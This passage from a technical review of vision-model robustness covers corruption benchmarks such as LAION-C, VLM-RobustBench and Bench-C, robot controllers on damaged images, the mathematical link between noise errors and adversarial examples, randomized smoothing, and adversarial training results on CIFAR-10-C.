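| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 → 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 → 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | Changes of 50 → as much as 255 steps |

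Each distortion targets a cue that models might rely on. Mosaic and Stickers add misleading detail, so a model has to use the whole image. Glitched and Vertical Lines destroy texture.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and listed full scores for 16. The best of those 16, a very large vision transformer called EVA-G, has an average accuracy of 67.5%. A recent version of ResNet-50 scores 19.9%, and guessing would give about 6%. The two models are much closer on undamaged ImageNet photographs, where EVA-G scores 89.8% and ResNet-50 scores 81.2%.

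LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models in a similar order. Across 40 models, their rankings have a Kendall's τ of 0.66, which means they order about 83% of model pairs the same way. If success on ImageNet-C also predicts how well a model handles LAION-C's mosaics and stickers, exposure to blur and noise in training can't explain all of that success.

Li and colleagues describe LAION-C as a proxy for unseen challenges, which is reasonable but untested. They chose distortions that don't occur naturally, so no set of real photographs exists to check whether a high score predicts how well a model handles camera images.

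### People compared with models

Li and colleagues had 19 students each classify 600 distorted images in a laboratory. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. These conditions were much easier for people than those in Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 comparison, which showed each image only briefly.

The table compares average accuracy over the five levels. The last column gives the best of the 16 vision models listed in full.

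| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best models match or beat the best people on most distortions. People are still slightly better on Mosaic, and they outperform every model on Vertical Lines at its strongest level.

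Picking the best performer for each distortion favours the models, because there were more models than people. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw each one. Even so, EVA-G alone averages 67.5% over all six distortions, while the best people on each distortion average 55.2%. Less than a decade earlier, Dodge and Karam, and Geirhos and colleagues, had found that people did far better than networks on blur and noise.

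The models also make different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person is right on 60% of images and a model on 70%. By chance they would both be right on 42% and both wrong on 12%, so p_e is 54%. If p_o is 70%, κ is 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

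The models' values reached only about 0.4, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models and people use different strategies. It would help to know how consistent people are with one another, but only one person saw each image, so this experiment can't show that.

One of those strategies is probably to use the background. At the strongest level, stickers cover 92% of the object on average, but a model may still correctly label an image "boat" from a strip of visible water. Part of the models' lead on Stickers and Geometric Shapes may therefore come from recognizing the scene rather than the object.

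Some models may also have been trained on similar images. EVA's training included masked image modelling, in which developers hide patches of a picture and train the model to predict what is missing. Li and colleagues suggest this could explain the high scores on partly covered objects. If so, covered objects were somewhat familiar to EVA, and LAION-C has a mild form of the problem it was meant to solve. The scores only partly support this explanation, since BEiT-v2, also trained with hidden patches, scores 43.8% on Stickers but 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

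The figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers need caution because the paper's results for them are inconsistent. Before extra training, one vision transformer scores 64.4% on Geometric Shapes in the overall results, but its scores at the five levels average 12%. On Stickers, its overall score is 24.6%, but the average across levels is 45%. For the other four distortions, the overall scores agree with the averages.

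### Can the images still be recognized?

Low scores on LAION-C would not show that models are fragile if the distortions had erased the subject. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six distortions added. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, while its accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed.

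The images therefore keep enough information for a model to classify most of them. The extra training raised accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines corruption from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the model had been missing much of the usable information. On the strongest Stickers corruption, however, accuracy reached only 14.3% even after this training, so failure on those images is weak evidence about a model's robustness.

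The experiment does not show that a model could find this evidence without retraining. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model uses cues that people don't, and they ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Li and colleagues tested two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 LAION-C images. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both above the average person. When GPT-4o made a mistake on the Stickers corruption, it usually named something shown on the stickers. Both models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times.

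Benchmarks made for vision-language models cover many more types of corruption. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models the whole path from taking a picture to a model receiving it, with 33 types of corruption along the way. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, which tests 34 abilities separately against 40 corruption types, so developers can see which abilities a given corruption harms. Qiu and colleagues needed 75 hours on eight graphics cards to test one model, so they also offer a version with 50 questions per ability that takes 6.3 hours.

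These tests face a problem that ImageNet-C does not. A model can answer some questions from the wording alone, and damaging the image won't affect those answers. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore also asked every question without its image. They define

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

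A relative corruption error of 100% means that a corrupted image helps the model no more than having no image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored only 7.1 points higher with images than without them. Strong elastic distortion lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, a relative corruption error of 104%, so the model did slightly worse with the distorted images than with none.

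VLM-RobustBench tests 11 openly available models from four families on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro. It applies 42 types of image change at three strengths and seven that are either on or off, such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 settings. Including the images raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of vision. The table shows how many points of accuracy the Qwen3-VL models lost on MMBench.

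| Change | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Strong compression does almost no harm, while changes that move or resample pixels do a lot. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because most of these models cut an image into small patches, and warping or resampling disturbs the contents of each patch.

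They also call severity a poor guide to difficulty, since mild glass blur lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points and a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. ImageNet-C's severity levels were never comparable between corruption types either, so this difference is less surprising than it sounds. More surprisingly, glass blur does less harm as it gets stronger in both the Qwen and InternVL families. The glass-blur settings may not form a single scale of difficulty for these models, even though the pictures look steadily worse to people.

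A model can lose points on a corrupted image because the corruption changed the correct answer, not because the model is fragile. Turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and flipping them left to right by 6.9. But a left-to-right flip changes the correct answer to "What is to the left of the cup?", and inverted colours change the answer to "What colour is the car?" The benchmark keeps the original answers, so it marks some correct replies as errors. Attribute comparison and image style are among the question types with the largest losses, and the correct answer to either can change with the image. Elastic distortion and upsampling are less likely to change the correct answer.

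Larger models were not consistently more robust. The 4-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings. The InternVL models did so in 8% to 10% of the settings, whatever their size.

Models that reason at length before answering lost more accuracy on MMMU-Pro when images were damaged. The reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 3.8 points on average, compared with about half a point for the standard version. But it started at 50.0%, compared with 35.2% for the standard version, so it remained far more accurate on damaged images. As with relative mCE, a model can show a small drop because it gained little from the images in the first place.

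### When corruption corrects an answer

Damaging an image sometimes improves a model's answer. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) found such improvements for whole models and tasks as well as for single questions. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, Bench-C, to test whether these gains are real.

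Sui and colleagues built Bench-C from 4,000 multiple-choice questions in six existing tests, which they ran through three small models under 19 types of image corruption at five severity levels. They kept 849 varied questions on which the small models' answers changed as the damage increased. This selection makes the benchmark sensitive, but they acknowledge that it also makes failures more common in Bench-C than in ordinary use.

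They then tested 13 larger models. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, but every model's average accuracy across all corruptions and levels fell, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and the largest loss. Among answers that were right on the clean image, 23% became wrong under corruption, but 10% of the wrong answers became right.

Corrupting images is bound to correct some wrong answers by chance. On a four-choice question, a model that switched at random from a wrong answer to one of the other three would be right a third of the time. If corruption changes many wrong answers and few right ones, accuracy can rise without the model perceiving the images any better.

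Accuracy alone can't separate this from real improvement, so Sui and colleagues look at the probabilities that a model gives to all the options. Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) uses two quantities. The mismatch C is the gap between a model's confidence in its chosen answer and the ideal, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The uncertainty S is the normalized entropy of the probabilities, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equal. With ΔC and ΔS for the changes from the clean to the corrupted image,

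RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ · [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ · [−ΔC]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is negative when confidence fits correctness less well than before. The first product adds a penalty when a model becomes more certain while its confidence fits less well, and the second reduces the credit for an improvement that comes with more uncertainty.

Three invented examples show how it works. Option A is always correct.

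| Effect on the answer | Clean A, B, C, D | Corrupted A, B, C, D | ΔC | ΔS | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.30 |
| Wrong to right | 0.40, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.16, 0.16 | +0.15 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| Right to wrong | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.90, 0.03, 0.03 | +0.50 | −0.47 | −0.74 |

In the "wrong to right" example, accuracy improves only because the wrong option loses more probability than the right one. The model is now close to guessing, and RAS is negative. Mild corruption can therefore raise accuracy while making the answers less dependable.

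RAS is more useful for examining single answers than for ranking models. Across the 13 models, average RAS and average change in accuracy have a correlation of about 0.97, so they put the models in nearly the same order. The reduced credit for uncertainty is also debatable, because a model should become less sure of a wrong answer in thick fog. Sui and colleagues calculate RAS from a model's internal scores for each option, which aren't available for many commercial models. For those models, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers, at extra cost.

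### Compressed models and newer ones

Phones and cars often run small models, or large ones with parameters stored less precisely to save memory. Erol compared the half-billion-parameter SmolVLM2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL compressed to four bits per parameter. On 100 images that both models had classified or described correctly, moderate blur made each model get three wrong.

Erol then ran the larger model at 16-bit precision on the same images and found no loss, which he takes as a sign that compression adds sensitivity to blur. The evidence for this is very weak because he chose images that the compressed model had got right, so its score started at 100% and could only fall. The 16-bit version started at 97%, and both finished at 97%. The models also differ in size, precision and design, as Erol points out, so their equal losses don't show that size is irrelevant.

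Tests of newer models use varied tasks and corruptions. *BRUCE* (2026) tests seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on scientific questions, mostly in chemistry. It sends the commercial models identical corrupted images as PNG files. Because the format is lossless, the test avoids the extra compression that lowered scores on ImageNet-C's released files.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tests GLM-5.3 on MMMU-Pro questions with brightened images. Tripling the brightness had no clear effect on its accuracy, which was about 61% on clean images. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points at six times the original brightness and by 16.7 points, to 44.4%, at twelve times. Multiplying brightness by twelve sets every pixel value above 21 (out of 255) to the maximum, which would wipe out most photographs. Black lines on white paper would survive, so diagrams may account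 for some of the remaining accuracy.

Training can still reduce the losses. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports better accuracy under severe noise, blur, weather and digital damage on all 11 of its test sets. On one of them, the strongest noise lowered an ordinary model's accuracy from 61.9% to 57.4% and the specially trained model's from 63.5% to 60.4%. The specially trained model led by 1.6 points on clean images and 3.0 points under noise, so only about half of its lead under noise is extra robustness.

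### Robots with damaged vision

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Errors can build up, unlike in a classification test, because a wrong movement changes the situation the robot faces next.

*StableVLA* (2026) gives success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, under ImageNet-C's corruption types. One set of its results at the strongest severity level follows.

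| LIBERO tasks | Clean | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 96.0% | 83.0% | 20.2% | 98.6% |
| Goal | 97.2% | 41.8% | 46.2% | 75.4% |
| Spatial | 72.2% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| Long | 93.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 17.8% |

The same noise that lowers the score on the Object tasks by 13 points makes the Long tasks almost impossible. A robot has more chances to go wrong in a Long task, which probably explains part of the difference. An average over all four groups would hide this difference. On CALVIN, a different robot benchmark, the score stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 under noise, blur and fog, compared with 0.46 on clean images. The controller may be robust, or it may have made little use of the camera even on clean images.

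Simulators can also change lighting more realistically than ImageNet-C's brightness corruption does. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the strength, direction and colour of the light and the pattern of shadows. It tests lighting separately from sensor noise, and also varies the camera position, the background and the wording of instructions.

The failures also occur on real robots. *RobustVLA* (2025) describes trials in which noise, dead pixels, motion blur and lighting changes caused standard models to misjudge the edges of objects or how far a task had progressed. Its remedy is to train the controller on whichever disturbances harm it most.

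*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) adds a second network that repairs each image before it reaches the unchanged controller. In simulation, this kept success rates close to those on clean images, even under severe corruption. The repair network can work with different controllers, but it has to learn from examples of corrupted images, so its usefulness on a real robot depends on how closely the corruption caused by a scratched lens or failing sensor resembles those examples.

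## The argument that errors in noise imply adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2019) argue that image corruptions and adversarial perturbations are closely connected problems, although corruptions arise by accident and adversarial perturbations come from a deliberate search. They reason that if a network mislabels even a small share of the noisy copies of a photograph, a change much smaller than the noise probably also causes an error. They support this with a calculation that assumes the set of images the network mislabels has a simple shape, and with a theorem that holds for any classifier but concerns noisy images instead of clean ones.

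### From an error rate to a distance

The calculation starts with a photograph that the network labels correctly, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in it. It has three premises:

1. The noise leaves the correct label unchanged, so any other answer is an error.
2. The network errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half.
3. Near the photograph, the errors fill roughly a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat wall.

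Researchers can measure μ by counting errors. The assumption that the decision boundary is flat is doubtful, because a neural network's boundary can take almost any shape.

Let d be the distance from the photograph to the wall. As in the first section, only movement straight towards the wall brings an error closer. Gaussian noise moves the image along any one direction by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. A noisy copy is therefore an error when the amount it moves towards the wall exceeds d.

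Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the probability of exceeding d is

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into the value t that produces it. Applying it to both sides and rearranging gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the network errs on 1% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so d, the distance from the image to the nearest error, is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies σ√n, or about 5.54, from the original. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

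Reducing the error rate moves the wall back only slowly, because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare. With σ still at 0.1, the formula gives these distances:

| Share of noisy copies mislabelled | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even under very strong noise, with σ at 0.6, a network would need an error rate below one in 10¹⁵ to keep the nearest error more than 5 away. People can hardly see a change of that size in an ImageNet photograph.

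### Why the gap grows with dimension

Noise gets longer as the number of dimensions grows, because each extra value in the image adds its own random change, but the formula for d does not include the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a point by 0.17, so an error at a distance of 0.23 would be farther away than most noisy copies. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same noise is typically 24 times as long as the distance to that error. On an ImageNet image, its length is about 39, which is about 167 times the distance.

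In high dimensions, nearly all noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the photograph. The wall cuts a cap off this sphere, and the cap's share of the surface is the error rate. A wall that cuts off 1% of a three-dimensional sphere's surface is 98% of the way from the centre to the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, it is only 4% of the way out, because almost the whole surface lies close to the equator parallel to the wall.

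*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* had already proved that a linear classifier, whose boundary is exactly flat, tolerates random noise larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √n. Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to classifiers with gently curved boundaries and used it to explain why networks that are easy to attack withstand noise so well. Ford and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, inferring that adversarial examples exist from the few errors that noise does cause.

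### Is the wall flat?

The panda photograph from the first section gives one test of the formula. Under noise with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula, which assumes a flat decision boundary, therefore predicts that the nearest image with that label is 0.246 from the original photograph. An attack aimed at the label found one at a distance of 0.189. The prediction is about 30% too large, which is fairly accurate considering that the noisy copies are 31.4 from the original.

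The attack that accepted any wrong label found an image classified as "indri" at a distance of 0.024, a tenth of the distance to the poodle prediction. If the boundary were flat at that distance, about 38% of the noisy copies would lie beyond it. Ford and colleagues report only how often noise produced poodles. Either the network also called many noisy copies indris, or the indri errors occupy a small region that noise rarely reaches. An error lies nearby in either case, but the second would mean that the formula can greatly overestimate a network's safety.

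Ford and colleagues also took many noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image, all of which their network had mislabelled, and averaged them. If the errors lie beyond a common wall, averaging should cancel the sideways movements, which differ from copy to copy, and keep the movement towards the wall. The average was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy, and the network still mislabelled it.

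For a broader test, they found the noise strength at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. If the decision boundary is flat, that error should be 2.33 times the noise strength away. Most results on their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to this prediction, although an adversarially trained network had errors somewhat farther away. Each plotted result was a median over 50 images, which can hide large departures from the prediction in single images such as the panda.

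Fawzi and colleagues tested flatness differently, by restricting an attacker to a random subset of directions. If one direction in a hundred is available, a flat decision boundary implies that the smallest successful perturbation is ten times its usual length. Over 1,000 images, the average length was within 4% of this prediction for VGG-19 on ImageNet and within 10% for a small network on CIFAR-10. This supports the assumption of a flat boundary up to about ten times the adversarial distance, but ImageNet noise can reach hundreds of times that distance.

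### The isoperimetric inequality

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which comes from an old geometry problem. Among all fields of the same area, a circular one needs the least fence. The inequality is a similar result about probability. Among all regions that Gaussian noise hits equally often, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by a distance ε in every direction. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) credits the first proof to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974.

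If noise lands in the error region E with probability μ, the inequality is

P( a noisy image lies within ε of E ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

Let ε* be the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error. At that distance, the left side is one half, so the right side is at most one half. Φ is at most one half only when its argument is zero or less, which gives

ε* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This is the same expression as before, but the inequality holds for errors of any shape. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) also uses the inequality as its main tool. Many such theorems apply only to simplified data, because nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs. Ford and colleagues avoid this problem by studying noise around a single photograph, whose distribution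 they choose.

However, the inequality bounds the distance from the noisy images, not from the clean one. Suppose that a network errs on exactly the points more than 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 photograph. Noise with σ = 0.1 usually has a length between 5.4 and 5.7, so about 1% of the noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is then only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the network is extremely robust around the clean photograph. Real networks don't seem to behave like this, but only experiments can confirm that.

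Ford and colleagues checked how close five networks came to the bound by running an attack on 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distances were close to the maximum the theorem allows. These networks would therefore have to make fewer errors in noise to become much more robust around noisy images.

### A digit classifier that breaks the pattern

Ford and colleagues found an exception in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It had been adversarially trained to resist small changes to every pixel, but this made it less accurate on noisy images. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black, it was 27.5% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The two had similar accuracy on clean digits, at 98.4% for the adversarially trained network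 and 99.2% for the ordinary one.

The network appears to achieve its robustness by thresholding, which turns every pixel fully black or fully white. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 0.2 cannot push a black pixel at 0 or a white one at 1 across it, so thresholding removes the change. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels past the threshold. Thresholding then turns them fully white, which makes the damage worse.

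Ford and colleagues explain the exception by saying that the network violates the flat-wall premise. The choice of norm may also matter, because the formula gives an l2 distance and this network is robust to l-infinity perturbations. Even with a flat wall, an l2 distance of 0.23 on a CIFAR-10 image can correspond to an l-infinity distance anywhere from 0.004 to 0.23. The l-infinity distance is smallest when every pixel contributes equally to crossing the wall, and largest when only one pixel matters. A network's error rate in noise therefore does not determine its l-infinity robustness.

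### What noise tests can miss

A network that makes few errors in noise can still be vulnerable to attack. The inequality sets a maximum for robustness around noisy images, and a lower error rate raises that maximum without guaranteeing that the network reaches it. A network could also have a tiny pocket of errors right beside the clean photograph. Noise would miss this pocket because, in thousands of dimensions, a noisy image almost never lands that close to the photograph. Similarly, Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on the thin shell of noisy images did worse on images inside the shell, closer to the photograph.

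Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied how often random noise would reveal an adversarial example that is known to exist. They assume a flat wall at distance d and draw random perturbations evenly from a ball of radius r around the image. The probability that a perturbation crosses the wall is at most

½ · (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

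For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball with ten times the radius of the adversarial perturbation, this is about one in ten million. Random testing would then miss almost every adversarial example.

Their experiments confirm that noise is a poor detector, although not as poor as the formula implies. They trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, and a simple attack fooled them on about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. With perturbations up to five times the size of the adversarial one, at least one fooled the network on only 2.6% of the images. At ten times the size, this rose to 41%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figure was 2.5% at ten times the size.

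A flat decision boundary at the measured distance cannot explain the 41%. Each noise sample would have a one in ten million chance of crossing it, so 2,000 samples would find an error on only about one image in 5,000. The simple attack may often have missed the smallest perturbation and so overestimated the distance. If the boundary were half as far away, about three in every thousand noise samples would cross it, and 2,000 samples would almost certainly find an error. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

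Sutton and colleagues conclude that noise is an inefficient way to detect or remove adversarial examples. This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' argument because the two groups consider noise of different lengths. In the worked example, the noise is 24 times as long as the adversarial perturbation, rather than five or ten times, which is long enough to occasionally push an image across the decision boundary. For these lengths, Sutton and colleagues' upper bound on the error rate is 3.3%, and the true rate is 1%.

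Errors in noise are therefore evidence of nearby adversarial examples, but finding no errors is only weak evidence that no such examples exist. Finding none in 10,000 noisy copies of an image doesn't rule out an error rate of one in 100,000. With σ = 0.1, a flat decision boundary that produces that error rate is only 0.43 from the original image.

The mathematics also applies only to Gaussian noise. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) extends the inequality to Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than others, and to other norms, including l-infinity. But a fixed change of brightness is not random. If a network errs when every number in a CIFAR-10 image rises by 0.1, there is an error at an l2 distance of 5.54 from the original image, but this does not imply that there is a closer one. Fog varies from image to image,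 but its patches have a particular structure and it also lowers the contrast, so an error in fog does not imply a nearby adversarial example in the way that an error in Gaussian noise does.

### Randomized smoothing

Accuracy in noise can also guarantee adversarial robustness, provided that the classifier is built to use it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analyse a method that turns any network into a new classifier:

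1. Make many copies of the input image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Let the network label every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Earlier researchers had proposed the method, but they proved weaker guarantees for it. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the majority vote stays the same for every perturbation with an l2 norm below

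R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this is 0.05 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.23. This equals the distance to the nearest error in the earlier example, but here it is a guarantee that no smaller perturbation changes the answer.

The proof for two classes goes as follows. Suppose an attacker shifts the photograph by a perturbation δ, which shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The network labelled 99% of the copies correctly before the shift, and nothing else about it is known. To find the worst case, Cohen and colleagues place the 1% of errors where the shift will move as many copies as possible. The best places lie far out in the direction of δ, because the shift increases the number of copies there by the largest factor. Errors placed in this way fill a half-space facing δ. In this worst case, the share of correct votes falls to

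Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With the same numbers, the correct share of the vote is 91% after a shift of 0.1 and 63% after a shift of 0.2. It reaches 50%, a tie, at 0.23. Any other arrangement of the errors leaves at least as many correct votes, so the guarantee holds for every network. No larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone. For a network with a flat decision boundary, smoothing changes no answers, and the guaranteed radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

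### The half-space as best and worst case

The isoperimetric inequality shows that, for a given error rate in noise, noisy images are farthest from errors when the errors fill a half-space. The same shape is the worst case for randomized smoothing, because it allows the smallest perturbation to change the majority vote over noisy copies of an image.

This is because the noisy images move differently in the two arguments. In the isoperimetric inequality, each noisy image can move in its own direction to the nearest error. If the errors fill a half-space, that direction is the same for every image, while errors in other shapes can lie on several sides and so be close to more images. In smoothing, one perturbation shifts all the noisy copies together, so it does the most harm when the errors all lie on one side and every copy moves towards them.

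The network that errs only beyond a distance of 5.71 has errors all around the photograph, so most noisy images have one about 0.16 away, each in a different direction. If an attacker shifts the photograph by 0.23, some noisy images move towards the errors and others move away, so the share of wrong votes rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. If the errors instead lie behind a flat boundary, noisy images are typically farther from an error, at 0.23, but shifting the photograph by 0.23 towards the boundary would make half of the votes wrong.

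### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so the underlying network may still misclassify the panda at a distance of 0.024. The network must also be accurate in noise, so Cohen and colleagues train it with Gaussian augmentation. They obtained the following results with ResNet-50 networks on 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the vote labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one stated.

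| Noise σ | Guaranteed l2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Stronger noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. These guarantees cover only small perturbations, since an l2 change of 1.0 can alter 1,000 values in an image by about 8 steps each on the 0–255 scale. The average fog corruption in CIFAR-10-C has an l2 size of 6.8, even though the images are much smaller.

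Smoothing also takes many runs of the network, because nobody can compute its exact accuracy in noise. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the largest radius they can certify is about 3.8σ. Predicting a label without certifying a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close.

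## Whether corruption robustness predicts adversarial robustness in trained models

The mathematical argument connects adversarial perturbations with errors in Gaussian noise, but it has little bearing on fog, blur or compression. For those, only tests of trained networks can show whether a good corruption score predicts that a network will withstand attacks. "Predict" can mean several things. People comparing published networks want to know whether those with high corruption scores also tend to have high adversarial scores, developers want to know whether training for one kind of robustness improves the other, and people worried about security want to know whether a network can have one kind without the other. Most of the evidence concerns the developers' question about training.

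### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

For each training image x with label y, the program searches within the radius ε for a perturbation δ that raises the loss L as much as possible. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The network is never trained on fog, blur or compression, so any improvement on those corruptions is a side effect.

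Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. Some of their results, averaged over the five severity levels, are as follows.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | +11.3 |
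| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |
| Average of 15 types | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 |

The average rises because of a few large gains. Without glass blur and the three noise types in Ford and colleagues' set, it falls from 83.4% to 81.9%. They note that adversarial training does better than Gaussian augmentation on every kind of blur. But most of its improvement on blur over ordinary training comes from glass blur, the most noise-like of the blurs.

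The losses on fog and contrast grow with severity. At the mildest contrast level, accuracy drops from 94.7% to 86.7%, and at the strongest it drops from 85.7% to 55.3%. At the strongest fog level, it drops from 76.6% to 44.2%. The frequency explanation fits these losses, since adversarial training, like Gaussian augmentation, makes networks more sensitive to changes in the lowest frequencies.

### Losses on ImageNet

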